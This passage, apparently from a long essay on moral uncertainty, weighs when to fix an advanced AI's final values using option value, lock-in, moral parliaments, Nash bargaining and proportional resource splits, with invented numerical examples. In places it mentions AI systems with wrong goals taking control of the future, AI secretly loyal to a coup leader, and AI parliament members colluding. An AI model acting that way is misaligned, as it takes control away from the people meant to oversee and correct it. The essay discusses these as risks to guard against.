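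A more reliable inquiry makes up for some of this risk. In general p must exceed 0.6/r, which comes to 0.67 for an inquiry that is right 90 percent of the time and 0.6 for an infallible one. At 65 percent reliability, p must exceed 0.92. What happens in the wrong hands can matter even more:

| Score of the future in the wrong hands | Waiting is better if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50 (someone picks A or B at random) | 0.33 |
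| 0 | 0.75 |
| −100 | 0.89 |
| −1,000 | 0.98 |

These figures assume that committing is certain to succeed. Suppose instead that an attempt to commit to A has an 80 percent chance of working and is worth 0 if it fails. The attempt is then worth 48, and if the choice falling into the wrong hands is also worth 0, p only has to exceed 0.6 for waiting to be better. The developer therefore has to compare the risk of losing control of the choice while waiting with the risk of the commitment failing.

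### Option value where people need it least

Most of the debate about p has concerned human extinction. Bostrom argued in 2013 that people deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should see "great option value" in preserving humanity's ability to recognize value and steer toward it. MacAskill's thesis made a similar case, since a humanity that survives can still choose to end itself later.

In its simple version, this argument is that people with downside-focused views should help humanity survive and leave moral philosophy to their descendants, who can decline to settle space if that turns out to be best. Lukas Gloor calls this version naive in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (last revised in 2021). Downside-focused views give preventing severe suffering priority over creating good things. People who hold them worry most about s-risks, which DiGiovanni defines in *Beginner's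 guide to reducing s-risks* as risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale.

Gloor objects that this applies a downside-focused morality "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed". If thoughtful and modest altruists control the future, they will already have averted most bad outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control.

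Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, sorts the possibilities by whether later people can change course and whether they would want to if the future looked bad:

| | Would want to change course | Would not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Able to change course | Option value, but the future probably looks good anyway | No option value |
| Unable to change course | No option value | No option value |

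The top left cell might contribute little. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all futures belong there, and 2 percent of those still turn out badly enough that people should stop. In the other half, 20 percent turn out badly and nobody stops. The option of stopping then prevents only one bad future in eleven.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, accept this objection even though they favor preventing extinction. They think most of the harm would come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI with the wrong goals, who would make worse decisions than people could make today. DiGiovanni adds that if people settle space before they have reflected together, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard for them to coordinate on any moral priority. *The option value argument doesn’t work when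 it’s most needed* suggests that a world would probably not be so terrible if its inhabitants were able and willing to stop what made it terrible.

### Which steps apply to an AI's values

The first step of the objection still applies unchanged. If a dictator or an uncorrectable AI controls the future, the inquiry's conclusions make no difference, and p measures the risk of this happening.

The second step, that good deciders hardly need the option, applies to the choice of an AI's values only for some moral views. In the extinction debate, the option is an emergency brake that wise and capable people seldom have to use. But such people can easily give an AI the wrong values. In the invented example, they would score 60 by acting on today's credences and 80 by acting on the results of the inquiry, so the whole benefit of waiting arises in futures where good deciders are in charge.

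How much decent people gain from further inquiry depends on how hard it is to reach the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia scored 0.8 on the bounded views but only 0.0001 on the unbounded one. On the unbounded view, decent people who skip the inquiry miss out on almost all the value they could have achieved. On a downside-focused view, they have probably already prevented most of the harm that matters, and Gloor's objection applies almost unchanged.

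The alternatives also differ. Extinction removes the bad agents along with the good ones, whereas committing an AI to final values can itself lead to a terrible future. Gloor warns about near misses, in which developers get an AI's values almost right:

- An AI that misunderstands the goal of creating as many happy minds as possible might create enormous numbers of minds in conditions that make some of them suffer.
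- Developers might give the AI a definition of suffering that leaves out, say, insect-like digital minds that they would have come to care about after more thought.
- They might succeed in installing exactly the values they wanted, and those values might be hateful.

Gloor is one of the main critics of option value, but he considers it very important that early and possibly flawed AI designs do not try to specify human values fully. He thinks the worst near misses could contain more suffering than a typical future under an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human values, so he fears a botched attempt more than a delay. He suggests deferring the choice and first building a low-impact AI that prevents arms races and gives everyone more time to think.

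He also guesses that a realistic near-paradise is about forty times less likely than the many futures in which people or machines settle space and produce far less happiness. This estimate is discouraging for anyone hoping that later deciders will get things right, but it also lowers the expected value of committing today, since it covers every way the future's values might be set.

One reader of the essay on option value complained that its title would lead people to think that keeping options open never works, when the essay only disputes this as an argument for preventing extinction. The complaint is half right for the choice of an AI's values, because the essay's claim that good deciders have little left to decide doesn't apply there, but its worry about who ends up in control does.

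Gloor himself accepts that option value counts for something, and gives three reasons:

- Some risk of severe suffering would remain even after long reflection, so good deciders could still reduce it.
- Later people will know more. New ideas about infinite ethics, for example, could change which risks look largest.
- If many people come to believe, after long reflection, that creating happy lives matters greatly, the future will probably contain more of what that view values than it seems to from here.

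The first two reasons apply directly to an AI's values, but the third applies only to the extent that people's reflection shapes what happens, which again depends on p.

### Humanity's options and one's own

Even thoughtful deciders may want something different from what the person who deferred to them wanted. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* says the argument works best when people preserve options for themselves, and even then they can lose their ideals or become selfish. Humanity is a very different agent from the individual who defers to it. The people who control the future might accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, endorse harsh retribution, or value free will more than preventing harm. The commenter imagines AIs that want to fill the universe with paperclips but first pause for a long reflection on whether to make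 them green or blue, or to make staples instead, which would reassure nobody else.

In the example, suppose that p is 0.9 and that s is the probability that the later deciders' idea of a right answer matches the developer's. Waiting is worth 0.9 × s × 80 = 72s, so it is the better choice only if s exceeds 0.83. s could be high if there is a moral truth that any careful inquirer can find, but if subjectivism is true, it could be low however carefully the deciders think.

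This gives a developer with unusual values a reason to commit to them now, and therefore gives everyone else a reason to stop that developer. Hardly anyone alive will choose an AI's final values, so almost all of us are choosing between trusting strangers at one company or government today and trusting other strangers later. The later group might at least be larger and better informed.

### How values could become fixed during the wait

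Values can become locked in across the world even if a developer leaves an AI's values open. "AGI and Lock-in", by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, defines global value lock-in as a change from a situation where powerful actors might adopt many different values to one where they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Under this definition, lock-in can happen without anyone deliberately choosing it or giving an AI final values.

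An AI that enforces a constitution forever is only one way for this to happen. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes several others.

- **Rulers who don't die.** If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed successors.** People will probably be able to choose the preferences of the AIs they create, and perhaps of their children. A dictator would not need to watch a population that someone had designed to approve of the regime.
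- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt. Members of a political party might do the same to prove their loyalty.
- **Claims on space.** If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets there first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output.

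Some of these would also make the inquiry less reliable. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, people who live for a thousand years and design their children to agree with them would lower r as well as p. This conflicts with the case for interim aims, because the medicine that makes a long wait tolerable on a person-affecting view would also keep today's rulers alive.

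Some people would probably try to fix their values permanently, since people have often tried with poorer tools. In the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, the forces of Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

They also would not need a method of permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control, and he thinks it may already be possible to pass that point.

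If a developer waits and the chance of losing the choice to the wrong hands is 10 percent in every decade, the probability p that it has not been lost falls below 0.75 after about 27 years. Keeping p above 0.75 through a million years of reflection would require a constant yearly risk below about one in 3.5 million. But if the risk starts at 10 percent in the first decade and halves in each later one, p never falls below about 0.81, however long the wait. A very long wait is therefore reasonable only if its first few decades make the rest much safer.

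### Pauses that extend themselves

MacAskill hopes that a good process for making these decisions can become self-sustaining once it starts. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, he imagines that the country leading in AI pauses development for one month, which is much easier to agree on than a pause of decades. By the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another month, and later several more. Or that country might invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month proved too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. He thinks the process might take months or thousands of years, depending on how much people relied on AI advisers.

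This idea is appealing and requires very little wisdom at the start. But leaders who keep extending a pause for good reasons and leaders who keep extending their own emergency powers can look much the same for a long time. MacAskill's proposed expiry dates for new laws would be a safeguard if people outside the leadership had to approve each renewal. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) adds that such a deadline could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years. This would suit a society whose AIs can do a great deal of thinking between elections.

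The same essay lists more direct ways of keeping power from falling into a few hands. It draws on an article by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who warn that AI systems could make coups easier by being loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly. Developers could train systems to refuse to help with a coup, and governments could buy military AI from several suppliers. Countries could also agree to postpone large claims on resources in space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country with a brief lead could use that energy to make its dominance permanent.

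Some measures have conflicting effects. A country with a large lead in AI can pause without being overtaken, but that lead also brings it closer to ruling everyone else. MacAskill thinks even a democracy could turn autocratic once its economy and army no longer depend on human labor.

There is also reason to suspect that p is low where one developer's restraint matters most. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill borrows the point, from an essay by Trammell, that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be uncoordinated or badly led. Likewise, if a single developer's decision to wait is all that prevents a hasty and permanent choice, the other people involved are probably not very patient or careful, and one of them may make the choice instead.

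### Banning the worst outcomes first

Someone who wants to postpone the choice but fears that the wrong people will make it later could settle a small part of it now. For example, nations might permanently forbid creating vast numbers of suffering minds and leave everything else open.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 0.8, that the future is worth nothing in another 15 percent of cases, and that the remaining 5 percent are catastrophes that score −500 on both theories. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.05 × 500 = 39, less than the 60 from committing to A, assuming that committing carries no such risk. A ban that reliably turned the catastrophes into futures worth nothing would raise the value of waiting to 64, making it the better choice without raising p.

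Whether a ban also raises p depends on what it forbids. Rules against coups and secret loyalties protect the later choice directly. A rule against mass suffering mainly limits the damage if that choice is lost, though it might raise p slightly by giving people less reason to seize control out of fear of what their rivals would do.

A ban could also lower p. MacAskill warns in both essays on escape velocity that the world might begin with a few minimal moral norms and slide into a much fuller lock-in. In the example, if the ban lowered p from 0.8 to 0.74, waiting would be worth 59.2, slightly less than committing to A. A ban that forbids too much could also make good futures less valuable. If p stayed at 0.8 but their value fell by more than about 6 percent, the developer would again do better to commit.

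An early ban is most valuable under downside-focused views. Gloor compares a 10 percent chance that the world goes on as it is forever with a 10 percent chance of suffering across many star systems. Reducing the chance of the second outcome by one percentage point would prevent far more suffering than replacing the first outcome with a paradise.

People who care about both happiness and suffering may want a ban as well. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bad things such as suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things such as happiness. Suppose the only danger in waiting is a future with as much suffering as the best one has happiness. With these weights, that future would score between −400 and −1,000. Waiting would beat committing to A only if the chance of that future were below 4.2 percent at the lower weight,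 or 1.9 percent at the higher one. MacAskill nevertheless suspects that making good futures better is generally a higher priority than preventing s-risks, partly because he expects people to miss good opportunities more often than they create terrible things, and because s-risks are hard to reduce.

It is harder to decide what form the ban should take than whether to have one. If later people can repeal it, so can a tyrant, and it will fail when it is most needed, as Gloor says option value does. If nobody can repeal it, any mistake in it is permanent, including a definition of suffering that leaves out minds that can suffer. Writing the ban into an AI's goals carries a further danger that Gloor describes. Hostile AIs could threaten what an AI with human values cares about, and might cause suffering on purpose to make it surrender its resources.

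These problems are a reason to permanently ban only the few things that almost every moral theory condemns, and to put broader protections among the AI's interim aims, where people can still correct them. The ban should also be precise about what it prevents. Gloor points out that people with almost any value system would want to remove a pocket of suffering from an otherwise wonderful future, but very few would accept a remedy that also removed the happiness.

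## What a moral parliament would decide about waiting

Almost every moral theory supports a ban on the worst outcomes, so agreeing on one takes little negotiation. Theories disagree much more about when to choose an AI's final values, and maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) can settle that disagreement only by measuring every theory's gains and losses on one scale. A moral parliament is meant to avoid the need for a common scale. Imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to our credence in it, and they vote or bargain until they reach a decision.

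### From a metaphor to a voting rule

Bostrom described the moral parliament in a January 2009 blog post based on joint work with Toby Ord, and called it "a kind of metaphor". His example is a person with 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence over most of the person's life in return for help with the few issues they care about most. The person might then give part of their income to research on existential risk and otherwise live selfishly.

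Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, worked the metaphor out in more detail. They favor a method called proportional chances voting:

1. Each theory gets seats in proportion to its credence. In the invented example of the AI's values, T1 has 60 of 100 seats and T2 has 40.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or promise to support a compromise.
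3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. A lottery picks the winner, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

If the option with the most votes won, T1's delegates would have no reason to negotiate with T2's. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) makes the same point about real politics, where even a faction with 49 percent of the seats may be unable to influence any decision. In a lottery, each vote for value set B adds a percentage point to the chance of the result T1's delegates like least, so they have a reason to offer T2's delegates something better.

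A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supported, so Newberry and Ord keep a trick from Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins. This works because the delegates are imaginary and never learn how the decision is actually made.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the result with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 percent credence that only human welfare matters, which favors the pie, and 30 percent that vertebrates matter too but clams don't, which favors the linguine. She has 10 percent credence that all animals matter, which favors the curry, and 20 percent that pork is forbidden but either of the other dishes is allowed. Under My Favourite Theory, she would choose the pie. The linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 percent.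 But Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because it is the only dish that no delegate strongly objects to.

MEC is less likely to choose a compromise. Suppose the developer could also choose a mixed value set M, which scores 65 on T1 and 45 on T2. Both theories rank M above the lottery, which scores 60 on T1 and 40 on T2, so the delegates have good reason to agree on M. Under MEC, M averages 57 and A averages 60, so A wins. M would win only if a point on T2 were worth between about 1.17 and 1.77 points on T1. A developer who is confident that the two kinds of point are worth the same might reasonably stay with A, but one who has no idea of the exchange rate has more reason to follow the delegates.

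### Fanaticism, and the price of avoiding it

The parliament limits fanaticism because it allots seats by credence, regardless of how much is at stake according to each theory. Under MEC, a credence of 0.001 in a theory that scored any permanent choice at −100,000 was enough to keep the AI's values open forever. In a parliament of a thousand delegates, that theory has one. That delegate can trade votes on other issues for influence on this one, but has only one vote per issue to trade.

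This protection has a drawback. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal, includes a case with a single decision and two theories. An option is vastly worse than the alternative under one theory, but a tiny bit better under the other, which is slightly more probable. Because the delegates have nothing else to trade, the parliament follows the slightly more probable theory. One participant suggested that the delegates should negotiate before they know which decisions they will face, so that each could ask for influence where it would matter most.

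Newberry and Ord admit to another serious problem, which is that a parliament's choices can go around in a circle. Here is their example adapted to an AI's values, with three equally probable theories:

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Commit to A | Commit to B | Wait |
| Second | Commit to B | Wait | Commit to A |
| Third | Wait | Commit to A | Commit to B |

Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to waiting, and two thirds prefer waiting to A. If the parliament first compares A with B and then compares the winner with waiting, it will wait. If it starts by comparing B with waiting, it will commit to A. Newberry and Ord think some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable. They cite Nick Beckstead's work on uncertainty about facts, which found that any rule is fanatical, too timid about large payoffs, or liable to such cycles.

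### What delegates expect from an inquiry

Suppose the parliament with 60 delegates for T1 and 40 for T2 now considers waiting. If the delegates make no deal, they expect a lottery between A and B, worth 60 to T1 and 40 to T2. If they agree to wait, the AI will get whichever values the inquiry supports, and the inquiry is right 80 percent of the time.

Whether they agree depends on what kind of delegates they are. They might be believers, each certain of the theory they represent. T1's delegates would then expect the inquiry to favor T1 with probability 0.8, so waiting would be worth 80 to them. T2's delegates would expect the same for T2. Both sides would expect to do better than in the lottery, so both would accept.

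The delegates might instead be like lawyers, who want their client to win but don't assume the client is right. They would then use the developer's credences to predict the verdict. The inquiry has a 56 percent chance of naming T1, so waiting would be worth 56 to T1 and 44 to T2. T1's delegates would refuse, because waiting would lose them 4 points. T2 would gain only those 4 points, so its delegates couldn't win T1's over by offering a better chance of A.

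Believers are the better model for a developer who wants to act well because, as in Russell's oracle case, the developer has no reason to care how a theory scores cases in which it is false. Believers on both sides expect to win 80 percent of the time, although only one side can win. Their agreement to wait doesn't depend on this overconfidence, because the developer, who is certain of neither theory, also expects the AI to get the right values 80 percent of the time.

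The lawyers' objection also depends on what happens after the inquiry. Suppose the developer updates the seats to match the new credences and the delegates expect another lottery. A verdict for T1 would give T1 about 86 seats, and a verdict for T2 would leave it with about 27. The average, weighted by the chance of each verdict, is 60, the number of seats T1 has now.

| What the delegates expect | T1, believers | T2, believers | T1, lawyers | T2, lawyers |
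|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery today | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Wait, then follow the verdict | 80 | 80 | 56 | 44 |
| Wait, then hold a lottery with updated seats | 74 | 61 | 60 | 40 |

An essay on internal bargaining from the Happier Lives Institute, a research organization, questions whether this approach can explain why moral information is valuable. Its example is a person who is 60 percent confident in one theory and 40 percent in another, and who suspects that studying ethics would leave them evenly split. The first theory's delegates would oppose studying because they would lose influence, and the second theory's delegates would support it. The example is flawed because a person who expects study to lower their credence in the first theory to 50 percent on average should lower it now. In the table, by contrast, the lawyers for T1 expect to lose nothing on average if the seats are updated.

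The essay suggests adding some undecided delegates, for whom study would be useful. An undecided delegate with the developer's credences would vote to wait, because waiting raises the chance of the right values from 60 to 80 percent. But this delegate needs an exchange rate between the theories to treat success on T1 and success on T2 as equally good, and the parliament was supposed to make such a rate unnecessary.

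Even believers need to be able to make binding promises. If T2's delegates vote to wait as agreed but T1's break their promise and vote for A, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 to T1, more than the 80 it would get by keeping the deal. T2 could likewise get 88 if its delegates voted for B while T1's kept the deal. If both sides cheat, T1 gets only 60 and T2 only 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both lose if both cheat. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* describes a voting method that could help, in which voters promise to approve a compromise if others do too.

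### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, drop the voting and treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. They use a standard result from economics, the Nash bargaining solution, adjusted so that more probable theories have more bargaining power. It selects the option a with the highest value of

Πᵢ (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^pᵢ

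where uᵢ(a) is the option's expected score on theory i, dᵢ is what theory i would get if the talks failed, and pᵢ is the credence in theory i. The symbol Π means that the theories' gains are multiplied together. Multiplying all of one theory's scores by ten changes every product by the same factor, so the result doesn't depend on a common scale. Splitting a theory into two identical versions doesn't change the result either, which avoids a well-known problem with My Favourite Theory.

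In the AI example, suppose first that the developer can only choose A, B or a lottery between them, and that failed talks would give each theory its worst result, 0. The best bargain is then a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of B. These chances match the credences in the two theories, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this holds for any choice between two options if failed talks would give each theory its worst result. The product for that lottery is 60^0.6 × 40^0.4, or about 51.0. Waiting easily beats it if the delegates are believers, with a product of 80, but narrowly loses if they are lawyers, with a product of about 50.9.

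The hardest part is deciding what would happen if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. In a real negotiation the facts settle this, but theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider using each theory's worst outcome, a lottery weighted by credence, or something set from outside, such as doing nothing. Suppose a developer that favors T1 would commit to A if there were no agreement. T1 would then get its full 100 points without a deal, no deal could improve on that, and the bargain would be A. Whoever chooses the disagreement point could therefore decide the outcome before the bargaining begins.

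The choice can even bring fanaticism back. Suppose A scores 100 and B scores 0 on a theory with a credence of 0.99, and the scores are reversed on a rival with a credence of 0.01. If failed talks would score −20,000 on the first theory but only −1 on the second, the Nash solution is B. Failure is so much worse on the first theory that the rival's preferred option wins despite its tiny credence. A downside-focused view could be in this weak position if a breakdown would let a tyrant take over.

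Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find two other problems. The first concerns a donor, James, who is torn between charities that fight poverty and charities that help animals. Many people in his position want to divide their money, and MEC often can't justify this. Nash bargaining can, but it rates a weighted coin toss for the whole sum as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that these people would be equally happy to toss a coin. The indifference is more troubling for an AI's values, because the coin toss might settle the future permanently.

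The second problem is that the answer depends on how we group decisions. Jenny is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two others, and whether to give money to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. Utilitarianism slightly favors the killing and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a fair coin for each. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, because this follows each theory on the choice where its preference is stronger.

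In their 2019 paper *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In the abstract of the published version, they describe which approach is better as an open question.

### Paying a theory to wait

Bargaining is most useful when waiting is worse than the lottery on one theory and better on another. Suppose the delegates are believers, but waiting destroys 40 percent of the future's potential value on T1. Waiting is then worth 80 × 0.6 = 48 on T1 and still 80 on T2. T1's delegates expect 60 from the lottery, so they refuse to wait, although T2's delegates would gain 40 points. T2's delegates can offer to give up part of that gain in exchange for the consent of T1's delegates.

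They might let T1's delegates choose the AI's interim aims. If T1 is a person-affecting view of the kind in Bostrom's timing models, its delegates could ask the AI to spend the wait developing medicine. Suppose this raises T1's score by 15 points and lowers T2's by 5. The deal then gives T1 63 points and T2 75, and both groups of delegates prefer it to the lottery.

If no such concession is available, T2's delegates can offer some chance of committing to A immediately. How large a chance they have to offer depends on the disagreement point:

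| If the talks fail | Chance of committing to A today | Worth to T1 | Worth to T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each theory gets its worst outcome | 23% | 60.0 | 61.5 |
| A lottery decides between A and B | 39% | 68.4 | 48.6 |

Concessions on an AI's interim aims are a better way to secure a delay than accepting an alarming 39 percent chance of fixing its values today, because people can change interim aims later. But the delegates can offer these concessions only if the parliament considers interim aims together with the timing of the final choice. Jenny's case shows how much the delegates could lose if the parliament decides the two separately.

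The deal also has to last through the wait. If the inquiry favored T2, its delegates would gain seats and might stop honoring a deal they no longer needed. The essay from the Happier Lives Institute argues that a stronger theory usually has reason to deal fairly with a weaker one, because it will want the weaker one's cooperation later. But the choice of an AI's final values may be the last decision that matters much to either side, so this incentive could disappear when the stakes are highest. Anyone who built a real moral parliament would therefore need some way to enforce the deal, since they couldn't assume, as one can in a thought experiment, that delegates keep their word.

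### A parliament of AI systems

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose building a moral parliament out of AI systems. They worry about evolutionary debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth, and that those values are therefore unjustified. A capable AI might encounter such an argument after its release and abandon the values its developers gave it. Hiding these arguments from the AI probably wouldn't work, and training it to accept some of them could lead it to accept too many.

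Dale and Saad would therefore give power to a group of AIs with different outlooks and let the group act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misled one member would probably fail to convince some of the others, so the group would do nothing. People could then correct the mistake by updating the members, and could keep a veto over the group's decisions.

As an illustration, they suggest training three copies of the language model GPT-4, one to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them made-up evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of evolution. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. They would pass the test if at least one voted no.

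The safety of such a group depends on how much its members really differ. If each of three members had a 10 percent chance of falling for a bad argument, and their errors were independent, all three would fall for it once in a thousand cases. If they all had the same flaw, all three would fall for it once in ten cases. Three copies of one model might share many flaws even after being trained to play different roles.

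Newberry and Ord can assume that their delegates believe in a lottery that never takes place, but the real AI members of this parliament might find out that there is no lottery. If T1's delegates knew that the option with the most votes would win, they would vote for A and get 100 points. A high threshold for action doesn't depend on deceiving the members. Dale and Saad also consider making the members reason and vote separately, because discussion could lead to groupthink or collusion. That would be safer in some ways, but it would prevent members who represent different theories from bargaining, so one side couldn't offer the other something in return for waiting.

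Suppose that fixing the AI's final values in the example requires 90 of the 100 votes, and that seats are proportional to credence. T2's 40 delegates can block A, so the values stay open without any deal. A single verdict from the inquiry wouldn't change this, since it would raise T1 to only about 86 seats or T2 to about 73. Two verdicts for the same theory would be enough, giving T1 about 96 seats or T2 about 91, if the errors of the two inquiries were independent. The threshold therefore makes the parliament wait for stronger evidence, and if inquiries kept contradicting each other, the parliament would never commit.

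Dale and Saad acknowledge that their approach assumes doing nothing for a while is safer than acting, and they mention combat and highway driving as exceptions. The contest over who controls the future could be another, since someone else might make their own values permanent while the parliament was still divided. Requiring unanimity could also make a large parliament too slow to be useful, and developers might then choose a less cautious system.

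### Deferring, or committing to a procedure

A developer who installs a parliament that updates its seats leaves the AI's final values open, so in that sense it is deferring. But if nobody can change the parliament afterward, the developer has committed to a procedure, and the procedure may largely determine the result. These are the outcomes for the original example, in which delay costs nothing:

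| Rule | Delegates are believers | Delegates are lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Most votes win, but delegates expect a lottery and can make binding deals | Wait | Commit to A |
| Most votes win, and delegates know it | Commit to A | Commit to A |
| Nash bargaining, with a lottery if talks fail | Wait | Lottery between A and B |
| Nash bargaining, with A if talks fail | Commit to A | Commit to A |
| 90 votes needed to fix the values | Values stay open | Values stay open |

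Even unanimity among moral theories may be a less reliable guide than it seems. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight a theory deserves can depend on the situation. Consequentialist theories, for example, assume that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, but often it can't. They show that when the weights vary with the situation in this way, the overall ranking can go against a preference that every theory shares.

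Suppose, with invented numbers, that a consequentialist theory scores committing at 90 and waiting at 95, while a duty-based theory scores them at 10 and 15. Both prefer waiting. But if the effects of waiting are harder to predict, the first theory might deserve a weight of 0.9 for committing and only 0.5 for waiting. Committing then averages 82 and waiting 55, so committing wins. This particular reversal depends on comparing how high the two theories' scores are overall, which a parliament can refuse to do, but it is still a reason not to build even the most obvious voting rule permanently into an AI.

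The developer also has to decide who gets seats. Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining moral theories from combining the views of people in a society. A parliament of theories might give many seats to a view few people hold. If the seats represent people instead, animals and future generations might get none. A theory nobody has thought of yet starts with zero credence and therefore no seats, and ordinary updating can never raise a credence of zero. The developer could reserve seats for such theories, but someone would then have to decide when a new theory should get them.

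The order of the votes also matters, since in the circular example it decided whether the parliament waited or committed to A. Control of the inquiry matters as well. If the delegates controlled it and behaved like lawyers, T1's majority would vote to end any inquiry whose verdict the AI had to follow. The power to investigate and reassign seats would therefore have to lie outside the parliament, with people or an institution whose reliability raises the same questions as before.

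Installing an interim parliament, one that people can amend or abolish, is a way of postponing the choice of an AI's values. Newberry and Ord suspect that fully specifying the right parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. A developer would have to solve that problem before installing a permanent parliament, but could install a temporary one while leaving both the problem and the AI's values open.

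## Dividing resources among moral theories

A moral parliament still has to settle on one plan. A civilization that controlled many star systems could instead give each moral theory a share of them. In the invented example, the developer could build an AI that permanently devotes 60 percent of all resources to value set A and 40 percent to B, matching the credences in T1 and T2. This hedged portfolio prevents the future from being a total loss if either theory is true.

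### Shares in proportion to credence

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) start with Jane, a donor who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favors deworming pills for distant children and one that favors soup kitchens in her own town. They think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a similar case, in which an investment banker plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60 percent credence in a theory that favors global health charities and 40 percent in one that favors fighting climate change for the sake of future generations.

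MEC hardly ever recommends a proportional split. Suppose each theory rates a dollar to its preferred charity as five times as good as a dollar to the other. If the banker gives h percent to health and the rest to climate, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (5h + 100 − h) + 0.4 × (h + 5 × (100 − h)) = 260 + 0.8h

Each extra percent for health adds 0.8, so health should get everything, for 340 points. A 60/40 split scores 308.

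Kaczmarek and colleagues count this against MEC. They think a morally uncertain person should look for a good compromise between theories rather than a good bet, as she would under MEC. Lloyd adds an argument from repetition. Someone who bets on a die many times can expect good and bad luck to average out, which is one reason to maximize expected value. Moral errors don't average out, because a theory that is wrong about one donation is wrong about every donation of the same kind. This is true, but it doesn't justify splitting resources. A patient who has to choose once between two drugs can't average out her luck either, and that is no reason to take half a dose of each.

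Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already does something like this and calls it worldview diversification. It divides its credence among several worldviews, which combine moral and factual positions, and allocates some resources to each. Kaczmarek and colleagues find the stated rationale somewhat imprecise. The approach is also a limited precedent for choosing an advanced AI's values, because a grantmaker that regrets its shares can change them in the next round of grants.

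The intuition behind splitting may also be a bias. Lloyd mentions research on people who spread their savings evenly over whatever funds they are offered. Given four bond funds and one stock fund, many put four-fifths of their money into bonds, and given the reverse they put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd agrees that this is irrational, but replies that his intuition about moral theories holds up much better when he reflects on it. He adds that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts, so a response that is irrational in one case may be rational in the other.

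His property-rights approach gives the intuition a more systematic basis. It gives each theory an imaginary owner, who holds a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the credence in that theory. The owners can spend their shares, trade them or sign contracts, and the decision-maker should do whatever the owners would collectively end up doing. Like the moral parliament, the approach needs no common scale and limits fanaticism, because each theory's starting share depends only on its credence.

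The drawback is that a theory's share never depends on how much is at stake according to that theory. If everything mattered a hundred times more according to T2, its share would still be 40 percent. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks nobody can compare stakes across theories. Anyone who believes that such comparisons sometimes make sense should consider this a serious drawback.

### When expected choiceworthiness favors a split

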